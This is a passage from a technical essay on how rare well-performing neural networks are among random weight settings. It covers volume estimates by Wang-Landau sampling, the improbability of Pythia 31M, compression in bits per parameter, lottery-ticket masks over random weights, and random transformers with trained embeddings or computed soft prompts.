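To go beyond a few dozen examples, researchers borrowed the Wang-Landau algorithm from statistical physics. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why direct counting fails. A single unit with 100 weights, each either −1 or +1, has about 1.3 × 10^30 settings, and checking them all at one per nanosecond would take more than 10^13 years.

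Pakman and colleagues use the algorithm to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. It works like this:

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), start an empty tally of visits, and set a factor f to e ≈ 2.718.
2. From the current setting, flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old setting.
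4. Multiply the estimate of g for the resulting pair by f, and add one visit to its tally.
5. When all pairs have had roughly equal numbers of visits, clear the tally, replace f by its square root and continue. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

An ordinary random walk would spend nearly all its time at the accuracies that most settings have. The rule in step 3 counters this by pushing the walk away from pairs with high estimates. If one pair has a million times as many settings as another, the walk visits both equally often only when its estimate for the first is a million times higher, so equal visits show that the estimates are in the right proportions.

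The first results from this approach favored the volume hypothesis. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (entropy here is the logarithm of a region's volume), applied it to separating two interleaved spirals of 20 points each, using networks with 116 to 258 parameters. At the same training loss, test accuracy averaged 83% to 87% over the available volume and 71% to 78% for networks trained with Adam. Typical networks that fit the data generalized better with more depth and worse with more width, as in matrix factorization.

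In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this to four tasks with a faster variant that uses simulation methods from molecular physics. High-volume networks generally matched or beat networks trained with methods such as SGD, and their advantage was larger in narrower networks.

*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports a further advantage of sampling networks by volume on modular arithmetic. After memorizing additional noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, kept about 75%.

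### From 30 to 600 examples

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict between these results and those of Peleg and Hein. They estimated volumes for training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images covering all ten classes, drawn from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Every weight was −1 or +1. The base network had 75,958 weights, a version with one more layer had 76,282, and a version with twice as many hidden units had 151,862.

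Even with Wang-Landau, this took a lot of computing. The researchers counted only settings with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a limited range around the peak. They divided that range into overlapping parts, ran a random walk for each part on a separate graphics processor, and occasionally swapped settings between neighboring walks. For the 300- and 600-image training sets, each walk took 412 million to 969 million steps, and the runs lasted 274 to 645 hours.

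Among parameter settings with no training errors, the volume peaks at one test accuracy and falls off so steeply on both sides that a random draw would almost certainly land near the peak. The table therefore uses the peak as the accuracy of a random fitting network. Each cell gives the test accuracy in percent for that random network, gradient descent on the whole training set at once, and SGD.

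| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
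| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

With 30 training examples, the random networks scored well above the 10% expected from guessing, but gradient descent scored 21 to 30 percentage points higher. With 600 examples, the gap was 5 to 14 points. The networks that fit the training data also differed less in test accuracy as the amount of data grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

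All twelve gaps, counting gradient descent and SGD separately, are smaller at 600 examples than at 30, but four grew slightly between 300 and 600. Whether a gap narrowed can also depend on how it is measured. On MNIST with the base network, random networks made 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell.

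The amount of data can't fully explain the earlier conflict, either. With only 40 training points, Zhang found an advantage for typical fitting networks, whereas gradient descent was still far ahead in the 300-image experiments. One possible reason is that Zhang's networks had fewer than seven parameters per example, while those of Pakman and colleagues had more than a hundred. The effect of width is also unresolved. Wider random networks did slightly better in five of the six comparisons in the table, about the same in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and worse in Zhang's.

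These experiments use small image datasets, so they don't show whether the gap closes at the scale of modern models. Pakman and colleagues also note that networks with binary weights differ from the usual networks with continuous weights.

These volumes are also only relative, because the walks covered a small part of the range of training error. They give the proportions among nearly fitting networks but not the chance that a random draw fits at all. Mele and colleagues could calculate absolute numbers for smaller networks by covering every level of training error and using the known total number of settings. As a rough guide to the scale, random guesses would match 600 labels with ten options each with probability 10^(−600), which is about 2,000 bits of selection.

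## How improbable a trained language model is

Random guessing cannot find a network as good as a language model, and the Wang-Landau walks covered only small classifiers. Scherlis and Belrose instead start from a trained network and estimate how much of the initialization distribution lies close to it.

### Measuring the region around a network

Close here means similar in behavior, which Scherlis and Belrose measure with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained network gives the possible next tokens probabilities p and another network gives them probabilities q, the divergence is the sum of p · ln(p/q) over those tokens, averaged over many contexts. Their usual limit is 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), roughly the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time.

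The trained network's neighborhood contains every point that a straight line from it can reach without crossing the limit on the way. Mathematicians call such a region a star domain. Let r(u) be the distance from the center to the edge in direction u. In n dimensions the volume is

V = (S/n) · E[r(u)^n],

where S is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 and E is the average over all directions. To estimate V, one picks random directions, searches along each for the distance at which the divergence reaches 0.01 nats, and averages r(u)^n. To get a probability under the initialization distribution, one adds up the Gaussian density along each line instead.

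With millions of parameters, this simple procedure gives answers that are millions of orders of magnitude too small. Suppose the neighborhood is an ellipsoid with radius 1 along half of its axes and radius 100 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean of the radii. But a random direction points a little along every axis, so the short axes limit how far it stays inside the ellipsoid, and it exits at a distance of about 1.41. With n parameters, the estimate is therefore too small by a factor of about 7^n, or 26 million orders of magnitude when n is 30.5 million. The average over all directions would still be exact, but the directions that contribute most to it are so rare that no feasible sample includes them.

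Large overestimates are very unlikely, because an estimate that is never negative and is correct on average has a probability of at most 10^(−m) of exceeding the true value by a factor of 10^m or more.

Preconditioning reduces the shortfall. It stretches the random directions along the axes where the network is least sensitive, then corrects the average for the stretching. In the ellipsoid example, the right stretch turns the region into a ball, so a single direction gives the exact volume. For language models, Scherlis and Belrose base the stretch on the Adam optimizer's running average of each parameter's squared gradient. Since overestimates are so unlikely, the preconditioner that gives the largest volume is the most accurate. They don't know how close their best estimates are to the true volumes.

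### One in 10^(360 million)

Pythia 31M is a small language model with about 30.5 million parameters. Scherlis and Belrose compared behavior on 20 texts with 10,926 tokens in total, and estimated that a draw from the initialization distribution lands in the model's neighborhood with probability

1 / 10^(3.6 × 10^8).

Multiplying the exponent by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 gives about 1.2 billion bits of selection, or 39 per parameter.

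A file with 16 bits per weight holds the whole model in about 490 million bits, which is fewer than this estimate. One reason for the difference is that large weights are less probable under the initialization distribution, so they take more bits to specify. In the paper's formula, description length increases with a network's squared distance from the origin, measured in standard deviations of the initialization. Specifying that a single weight lies in an interval 0.01 standard deviations wide takes 8 bits if the interval is at zero and 34 bits if it is six standard deviations out, although a file stores both weights in the same number of bits. The other reason is that the method underestimates volume and therefore overestimates bits. Scherlis and Belrose don't say how much each cause contributes to the 39 bits.

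The figure is thus mainly a lower limit on the probability. The neighborhood is very unlikely to be much rarer than one in 10^(360 million), but it may be more common.

### Tolerance, training and data

A looser limit on the divergence would make the neighborhood larger. The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how fast. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings behave identically. If V(c) is the volume of the nearby region where the loss is within c of its minimum, then for small c

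V(c) ~ c^λ.

Halving c therefore adds about λ bits of improbability. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πc, so λ = 1. If the loss is only w₁² and w₂ can be anything from −1 to 1, the region is a strip of area 4√c, so λ = 1/2. In general, λ is n/2 when the loss curves upward in every direction, and lower when some directions are flat.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect this to compression by giving each region of similar models a code of length log(total volume / region's volume), which is the number of bits of selection under a uniform distribution. They also estimated λ for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that models with a higher λ were harder to compress. Over much of training, the number of bits needed to store the weights rose almost linearly with λ.

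For Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose found that the neighborhood's probability grew roughly as c^(n/2), where c here is the limit on the divergence. Raising the limit a hundredfold, to 1 nat, would take only about 30 million off the exponent of 360 million. Other researchers' estimates of λ are well below n/2. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the difference comes from their use of KL divergence instead of training loss, or from the Gaussian distribution, which limits how much flat directions can add. The estimator may also contribute, since it rarely samples the flattest directions.

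The method is more informative for comparing networks than for absolute numbers. During Pythia 31M's training, the estimated volume dropped quickly at first and then declined smoothly, as expected if the model was absorbing information. Scherlis and Belrose also trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, and gave one of them an extra reward for mistakes on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network fit the training data but generalized worse, and its neighborhood was smaller. The difference was visible even on training images where the two networks' behavior was indistinguishable.

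More training data also shrinks the region of low loss. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured the region around a trained network where the training loss stays below 0.1. For an MNIST classifier with about 235,000 parameters, the largest radius they found was proportional to D^(−0.18) over a thousandfold range of D, the number of training examples. Volume is proportional to the radius raised to the power of the number of parameters, so ten times as much data shrinks the volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude, or 0.6 bits per parameter. The same increase in data shrinks the volume by 1.1 bits per parameter for a similar network on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photos, and by 0.3 for a convolutional network on MNIST. The exponents vary with the loss threshold, and nobody knows whether language models follow the same law.

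A network in a small region of parameter space can still generalize well. Fan and colleagues trained networks on all of MNIST. These networks also fit any small subset of it and generalize far better than networks trained on the subset alone, but they occupy much smaller regions among the settings that fit the subset. If training favors large volumes, as the volume hypothesis suggests, this would explain why training on little data never finds them. But on two other tasks, separating spirals and modular arithmetic, training sometimes found a network with a smaller region than networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions could still add up to a large volume.

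### Equally good models elsewhere

The Pythia figure covers one neighborhood of one model, so the density of all equally good models must be higher. Some of those models are exact copies with their hidden units in a different order. Each of Pythia 31M's six layers has 1,024 hidden units, and swapping two units along with their weights leaves the output unchanged. That gives (1,024!)^6 ≈ 10^15,800 equally probable copies, which reduces the exponent of 360 million by 15,800. Even if all 30.5 million parameters could be reordered without changing the output, that would give only about 10^(2.1 × 10^8) arrangements, too few to offset the improbability.

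Models that behave differently but predict text equally well could matter far more. The *PolyPythias* (2025) collection contains ten training runs at each of five model sizes, each run with a different random seed. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) measured a divergence of about 0.1 bits per byte of text between runs of the 410-million-parameter model. At four bytes per token, that is nearly 0.3 nats per token, almost thirty times the limit used for Pythia 31M. Smaller models differ even more. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that runs of the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they began, although each run kept improving at predicting text.

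Repeating the training produces a model outside the first one's neighborhood. Nobody has counted such neighborhoods. If each were as improbable as the one estimated for Pythia 31M, it would take about 10^(3.6 × 10^8) of them to make up a noticeable share of the initialization distribution.

A symmetry argument gives an upper limit on the combined density of networks that predict a given passage well. A model like Pythia draws the initial weights for every token in its vocabulary from the same distribution, so a random network is just as likely to predict the passage well as to predict the same passage with its tokens consistently swapped for others. Suppose the passage has 200 tokens, 120 of them different, and the standard is 5 bits per token, which means giving the whole passage a probability of at least 2^(−1,000). No network can do that for more than 2^1,000 passages, since the probabilities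 of all passages of that length add up to 1. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 2^1,874 swapped versions, so the density of networks that meet the standard is at most 2^1,000/2^1,874 = 2^(−874).

That is too small for guess and check to work in practice, but it is far larger than 2^(−1.2 billion). If Pythia 31M meets this standard, the density of networks that do is between these two values.

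### How many bits a language model needs

Research on memory and compression suggests that a useful language model needs far fewer than 39 bits per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and calculated how many bits each model saved in encoding them. The total stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not add storage capacity.

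The limit depends on the task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 for small transformers memorizing random labels. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Pythia 31M could hold about 110 million bits of information about its training data, less than a tenth of the 1.2 billion. One possible reason for the difference is that a great many parameter settings would do equally well, and the random starting point determines which one training reaches. Much of the difference could also come from the many bits that distant weights add and from underestimating the volume.

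Compression tests more directly how much of the detail in the weights matters. The usual method is quantization, which rounds a trained model's weights to a few allowed values. According to *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), the best methods need 4 bits per parameter or less, with only a minor loss of performance. *HBLLM* (Chen, Ye and Jiang, 2025) compressed a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to 1.08 bits per weight. The compressed model's perplexity was 6.71, which means its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 6.71 equally likely tokens. These compressed models are generally outside the original's neighborhood. Kishino and colleagues found that even 8-bit quantization changed the output of 50 popular models by a median of 0.44 bits per byte, more than the difference between training runs of Pythia 410M.

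Quantization still spends bits on every weight, even if the model has learned almost nothing. The method of Qiu and colleagues encodes the training process instead:

1. A "student" model generates possible batches of training text, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce.
2. A "teacher" model, which learns from real data, selects one of the batches.
3. The message records the number of the selected batch, and the student trains on it.
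4. The receiver, who has the same initial student, repeats the training from the list of numbers.

Each step adds roughly the KL divergence between teacher and student to the message, so the message is short when the two already agree. For models trained with the most efficient split of computing power between model size and data, the total is close to 1 bit per parameter. Among models with the same performance, larger ones took fewer bits in total. Pythia 31M may need more than 1 bit per parameter, because it trained on about 10,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for the efficient split.

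These code lengths can't be converted into densities under the initialization distribution, because a model with a short description can still occupy a small volume of parameter space. In requential coding, the receiver turns a short message into a trained model mostly by running gradient descent. One bit per parameter is therefore an estimate of how much selection is needed when every draw includes a full training run.

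## Untrained networks with a chosen mask or a few trained parts

A network can do well on a task even if most or all of its weights keep their initial random values. One way is to choose a mask, which sets some weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Another is to train a small part of the network and freeze the rest. Such results can make capable behavior look common in parameter space, so it matters how much of the skill comes from the random weights and how much from the mask or the trained part.

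### Weak and strong lottery tickets

In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that can be trained on its own to match the accuracy of the full trained network. They found such subnetworks by training the full network, setting its smallest weights to zero, returning the others to their starting values and training again. According to *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019), networks that had lost 95% to 99.5% of their weights in this way were as accurate as before. These smaller networks trained poorly when their remaining connections got new random weights.

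*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) describes the same dependence in vision transformers, where only the original mask combined with the original weights led to high accuracy. In smaller networks, Zhou and colleagues found that new weights worked well as long as each had the same sign as the weight it replaced. These results concern which networks are easy to train. Such a subnetwork, now often called a weak ticket, can't do the task until it is trained.

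The strong version of the hypothesis drops the second round of training and holds that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that already does the task, with every remaining weight at its initial value. Zhou and colleagues found the first evidence for this in a network with 266,000 weights that classifies MNIST digits. Without a mask it scored about 10%, which is chance, and a random mask didn't help. But when they trained a copy, noted which weights ended up large, and kept only those weights in the untrained original, accuracy rose to nearly 40%. Keeping only the large weights that had not changed sign during training gave about 80%.

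They then optimized the mask directly. They gave each weight a probability of being kept, sampled a mask from these probabilities at every training step, and adjusted the probabilities with SGD. The resulting accuracy was 95.3%. Replacing each random weight with a constant of the same sign, and scaling up the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones, raised accuracy to 98.0%, slightly above the 97.7% that the same network reached with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the best masked network scored 76.5%, compared with 78.3% after ordinary training.

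### Edge-popup

Sampling a new mask at every step makes the gradients noisy. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method without sampling, called edge-popup:

1. Draw all the weights at random and freeze them. Give each connection a score, also random at first.
2. In each layer, keep the k% of weights with the highest scores and set the others to zero. Run a batch of data through the network and calculate the loss L.
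3. For the connection from unit u to unit v, calculate ∂L/∂I, the rate at which the loss would change with v's total input I. Multiply it by w·Z, the signal the connection would carry, where w is its weight and Z is u's output.
4. Subtract this product, times a small step size α, from the connection's score s, so that s becomes s − α·(∂L/∂I)·w·Z. Do this for every connection, including those that step 2 left out.
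5. Repeat from step 2 with the next batch.

Suppose that raising v's input would lower the loss at a rate of 0.5, and that the connection would carry a signal of 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the connection's score rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01. If the connection would help on batch after batch, its score keeps rising until it enters the top k% and the connection "pops up" in the subnetwork.

Step 4 departs from true gradient descent. A tiny change in a score almost never changes which weights are in the top k%, so the true slope is zero, as it was for the threshold unit's count of wrong answers. Edge-popup instead calculates slopes without the cutoff, as if each weight's contribution rose smoothly with its score. Ramanujan and colleagues prove that when one connection replaces another under this rule, the loss on the current batch falls if the loss is smooth enough.

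"What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?" (2020) applied edge-popup, which trains a mask over fixed random weights, to Wide ResNet-50, an image classifier with 69 million weights. The weights in each layer had the same magnitude and random signs, and the mask kept 30% of them. The remaining subnetwork had 20.6 million weights and classified 73.3% of ImageNet photos correctly. ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights, reaches the same accuracy after ordinary training, and a trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%. When the random weights were drawn from a Gaussian instead, the masked network reached 68.0%.

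### Why a good mask exists

Ramanujan and colleagues explain these results by treating each subnetwork as a random draw. A large enough network contains so many subnetworks that at least one is almost certain to be good enough. This argument assumes the subnetworks are independent, although they share most of their weights. Later proofs avoid this assumption by building the target network one weight at a time.

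Suppose the target weight is 0.30 and the available random numbers are 0.62, −0.35, 0.18, −0.81 and 0.47. The closest single number is 0.18, but 0.47 + 0.18 − 0.35 is exactly 0.30. Five numbers have 32 subsets, and each extra number doubles the count, so the sums soon cover the range from −1 to 1 densely.

Getting within ε of every target in that range takes at least 1/ε sums, because each sum covers an interval of width 2ε and the range has width 2. That requires at least log₂(1/ε) random numbers. George Lueker proved that a constant multiple of log(1/ε) is also enough, with high probability. Finding a single random number within ε of the target takes about 1/ε draws. For ε = 0.001, that is about 1,000 draws, compared with a minimum of ten random numbers for subset sums.

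A network can form such sums by using two random layers in place of one target layer. An input connects to an output through k hidden units, where unit i has incoming weight aᵢ and outgoing weight bᵢ. If the units pass on their totals unchanged, the connection through unit i has an effective weight of aᵢbᵢ, and the mask determines which of these products are summed. With ReLU units, positive and negative inputs need separate sets of hidden units.

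The first proof of the strong hypothesis, by Malach and colleagues, required a very large random network. Pensia and colleagues then used Lueker's theorem to reduce the required size, as *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) recounts. To imitate a layer with d inputs and d outputs to within ε, the random network needs a hidden layer of about C·d·log(2d²/ε) units, where C is an unspecified constant. For d = 1,024 and ε = 0.01, this is about 38C random weights per target weight.

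Otsuka and colleagues extended the proof to attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. Their proof relies on attention multiplying matrices in pairs. How strongly one token draws on another depends on the product of a "query" matrix and a "key" matrix, and the result depends on the product of a "value" matrix and an "output" matrix. Each entry of these products is a sum that a mask can adjust. Masking a single random matrix can't imitate an arbitrary matrix, because each entry can only be zero or its random value. A random attention layer can therefore contain an approximation of any attention layer with the same number of inputs, if its hidden dimension is larger by a logarithmic factor. The result also covers whole transformers without normalization layers. In the paper's experiments, the error fell exponentially as the hidden dimension grew.

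In principle this includes transformers with the weights of a trained language model, but the proof gives no practical way to find the mask. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports lottery tickets in language models, but these tickets are small sets of weights to train further in models that were already pretrained.

### What the mask contributes

A network with n weights has 2ⁿ masks, so choosing one can supply up to n bits of selection. Zhou and colleagues point out that a masked network can be stored as the mask plus the random seed that generated the weights. The mask for their digit classifier takes at most 266,000 bits. The seed has nothing to do with digits, so everything the network has learned about them is in the mask.

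Choosing which 30% of the weights to keep in a Wide ResNet-50 can encode about 60 million bits. That is 2.8 bits for each weight of the trained ResNet-34 whose accuracy the masked network matched, not far below the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured as the storage capacity of transformers. The mask may use much less than its capacity, but it could hold about as much information as ordinary training might put into a network of that accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, where the number of possible masks is largest, and lowest near 0% and 100%.

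Training can also select each connection's weight from several fixed random values, instead of either keeping or zeroing a single one. In *Slot Machines* (Aladago and Torresani, 2021), each connection has K such values. With K = 2, or one bit per connection, an MNIST classifier reached 97.0% accuracy, and a six-layer network reached 85.1% on CIFAR-10. With K = 8, or three bits per connection, MNIST accuracy rose to 98.2%. Networks with only one random value per connection performed at chance.

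The existence theorems imply that almost every sufficiently large random network contains a good subnetwork, but only a tiny fraction of one network's masks may produce one. For example, given 20 random weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and a target weight near zero, on average about 460 of the 1,048,576 subsets have a sum within 0.001 of the target. A randomly chosen subset therefore succeeds about once in 2,300 tries, whereas a single new random weight would succeed once in 1,000. A good mask exists only because there are so many to choose from. With 100 target weights, each with its own 20 random weights, the fraction of masks that match every target this closely is about 10^(−336).

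Typical masks also fail in experiments. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing masks for a random network on Fashion-MNIST. Random masks that kept 10% of the weights scored 8.9% on average, which is about chance, while edge-popup masks of the same size scored 77.7%. SNIP and GraSP, two methods that pick weights using gradients at initialization, scored no higher than about 11%. Each average covers only three random networks. By the formula for failed draws, three failures rule out only densities of good masks above 63%, so this comparison doesn't measure how rare good masks are.

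Christopherson and colleagues consider it settled that a suitable mask exists and see finding it as the remaining problem. One difficulty is that edge-popup requires choosing in advance what share of each layer to keep. Their method lets the scores compete with an equal number of dummy scores, so this share can change during training. It took about as much computation as ordinary training and reached 78.0% with 10% of the weights, about the same as edge-popup.

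Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, argue that a mask learned from data should count as a set of binary parameters. They define a network's effective parameter count as the number of weights kept plus the mutual information between the mask and the data (the number of bits the data reveal about the mask). A mask that keeps 5% of n weights can carry up to 0.29n bits, or almost six bits per remaining weight. A very sparse network can therefore have far more effective parameters than remaining weights.

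A network provably needs a high effective parameter count to fit noisy data smoothly, so if it keeps few weights, its mask must depend heavily on the data. The proof doesn't establish how much information any particular method puts into its masks, but experiments supported the expectation that training the full network adds capacity. This would explain why researchers can find weak tickets after training but can't find them at the start without heavy computation.

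### Random layers with a trained readout

Researchers have also long used random networks without masks, training only the last layer. The random layers turn each input into many arbitrary features, and the trained layer, or readout, takes a weighted sum of them.

XOR shows how this can work. A single threshold unit can't compute it, but a readout can if it receives the two inputs and the output of one AND unit, because

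XOR(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 1 − 2·AND(x₁, x₂).

Any of the eight AND/OR-type functions can replace AND, with different coefficients. A random threshold unit computes one of these functions with probability 35.1%, so the probability that at least one of ten random units does so is 98.7%. The random units supply the nonlinearity, and training has to find only four coefficients.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) describes several lines of work that developed this idea. Kernel methods compare each input with stored examples, and Rahimi and Recht used random features to make them practical on large datasets. Other researchers proved that a trained readout on top of enough random units can approximate any continuous function. Reservoir computing applies the same approach to sequences. The reservoir is a fixed random network with feedback loops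 that carries traces of earlier inputs, and the readout learns to use them. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) notes that readouts on random convolutional networks have sometimes performed nearly as well as fully trained networks on images.

### Random transformers with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas trained only the embedding and unembedding layers of a transformer, leaving the middle layers frozen and untrained. The embedding layer turns each token and its position in the text into a list of numbers. The middle layers transform these lists, and the unembedding layer converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. The network's width is the length of these lists. At width 1,024, the two middle layers had 25 million frozen weights. The trained layers made up 0.4% to 2.4% of all parameters, depending on vocabulary size and input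 length.

The networks learned four tasks:

- **Modular addition:** add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199.
- **Recall:** read up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then give the value that belongs to a requested marker.
- **Decimal addition:** add two ten-digit numbers, with the digits in reverse order.
- **Parenthesis balancing:** decide whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

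The table gives the median test accuracy over ten random starts.

| Task | Frozen middle, width 1,024 | Frozen middle, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Recall | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

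The parenthesis result is the least impressive, because a simplified transformer that replaces attention with running totals also reached 97% on that task. That simplified model scored only 18% on recall and 26% on decimal addition. The networks can't have solved modular addition just by memorizing answers, because they were tested on the 5% of sums missing from the training data.

When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding layer, the network got 47.9% of the training sums right in modular addition but only 0.4% of the test sums, which is about chance. Training only the embeddings gave 100% accuracy on the other three tasks but 1.2% on modular addition. All four tasks reached 100% only when both the embeddings and the unembedding layer were trained.

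Zhong and Andreas call their explanation subspace selection. At width 1,024, each token is a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, and the random layers act differently in different directions. Training moves the embeddings into a few directions where these effects add up to the right computation, and the unembedding layer learns where to read off the answer. All four tasks can be done in few dimensions, and for modular addition Zhong and Andreas describe a two-layer transformer that needs only six. A wide random network has far more directions to choose from than a narrow one, which would explain why the network of width 16 failed at modular addition with its layers frozen but nearly succeeded with full training.

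Their measurements support this account. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 73% of the variation among the embedded inputs and 45% after the second layer. If the variation were spread evenly, ten directions out of 1,024 would account for 1%. In the fully trained network, the figures were 42% and 14%. The ten most active units accounted for about 3%, so training had not selected a small subnetwork the way a mask does.

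They also tested this explanation by training random transformers to imitate other small transformers with random weights. The error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 32. Random layers may therefore be usable only for computations that fit into a few dimensions.

Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic abilities are present in transformers before training and need only the right encoding of inputs and outputs. But the trained encoding can supply much of the solution. In modular addition, the trained embeddings arranged the numbers in circles, as fully trained networks do, so that adding two numbers became adding two angles. The frozen layers still had to combine the two positions, which the embeddings can't do alone. Training took 5,000 passes through the data for modular addition and ten million freshly generated examples for the other tasks. The experiment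 didn't measure how often randomly drawn embeddings would work, so it provides no estimate of density.

Tasks that require stored facts depend even more on the trained part. Zhong and Andreas trained networks of width 128 to memorize a random table of 262,144 entries. The fully trained network recalled 80.5% of the entries, or 2.88 bits per parameter. When only the embeddings and the unembedding layer were trained, the network recalled 4.5%, or 0.41 bits per trained parameter. The frozen random layers had no information about the table, so the trained layers had to store all of it, and they did so inefficiently.

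Language needs both stored facts and computation. A random transformer of width 512 with about 10 million trained parameters reached a loss of 2.64 nats per token (a perplexity of 14) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The best fully trained networks reached 1.35 (a perplexity of about 4). A fully trained network with only 0.7 million parameters did about as well as the random one. Adding random layers slightly increased the loss.

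The random transformer wrote mostly grammatical text that stayed on topic but made little sense, such as "Max were happy that Max learned that sharing is caring." Some of the grammar may not involve the random layers, because a transformer also passes each token's embedding directly to the unembedding layer, and together these two trained parts can learn which words tend to follow which. But the stories kept referring to a character named much earlier, which word pairs can't explain, so the random attention layers must have carried some information forward. Hsu and Lai cite Dong and colleagues, who found that language models can perform competitively with random, frozen attention if the other components are trained.

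### Prompting a random transformer

Hsu and Lai go further and leave every weight untrained, including the embeddings. They prove that a random transformer with a single attention layer can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions if given a suitable prompt. The prompt is "soft", meaning that it is a list of vectors that need not correspond to words.

The proof relies on a similarity between attention and an old statistical method, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. Given n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) of a function, this method predicts the value at a new point x by averaging the known values yᵢ, with weights proportional to exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²). Nearby examples count most, and h sets how quickly their influence fades. Attention also computes an average with exponential weights, so it can reproduce the estimator if the prompt makes the two sets of weights match:

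1. Assign one prompt vector pᵢ to each example.
2. Require that the attention score between any input x and pᵢ equal x·xᵢ/h² − |xᵢ|²/2h² + β. The missing term, −|x|²/2h², is the same for every example, so it cancels out of the average.
3. Require that pᵢ contribute the value yᵢ to the output.
4. Choose β large enough that the input's attention to itself has almost no effect.
5. Solve the resulting linear equations for pᵢ.

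For inputs with three coordinates, each vector must satisfy five equations. In the experiments each vector had 256 entries, which left plenty of freedom to satisfy them. When the weights are Gaussian, the equations have a solution with probability 1. The average squared error then shrinks with the number of examples at the best rate any method can achieve, apart from logarithmic factors. For a smooth function on the surface of a sphere, halving the error takes about four times as many examples.

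Almost every random transformer of this kind can therefore compute almost any reasonable function without training, given the right prompt. But the prompt contains examples of that function, one per vector, encoded for that network's particular random weights. The network contributes only a general way of averaging the examples, so everything specific to the function comes from the prompt.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a random language model would respond sensibly to written instructions, because real words have fixed embeddings that can't be tuned to the weights. Even soft prompts can be hard to find without the formula. Hsu and Lai tried to learn prompts for the fully random network by gradient descent and got nothing useful, probably because the large random weights made the attention scores too extreme for training. The prompts they calculated with the formula worked on the same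 network.

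## Guessing weights and guessing programs

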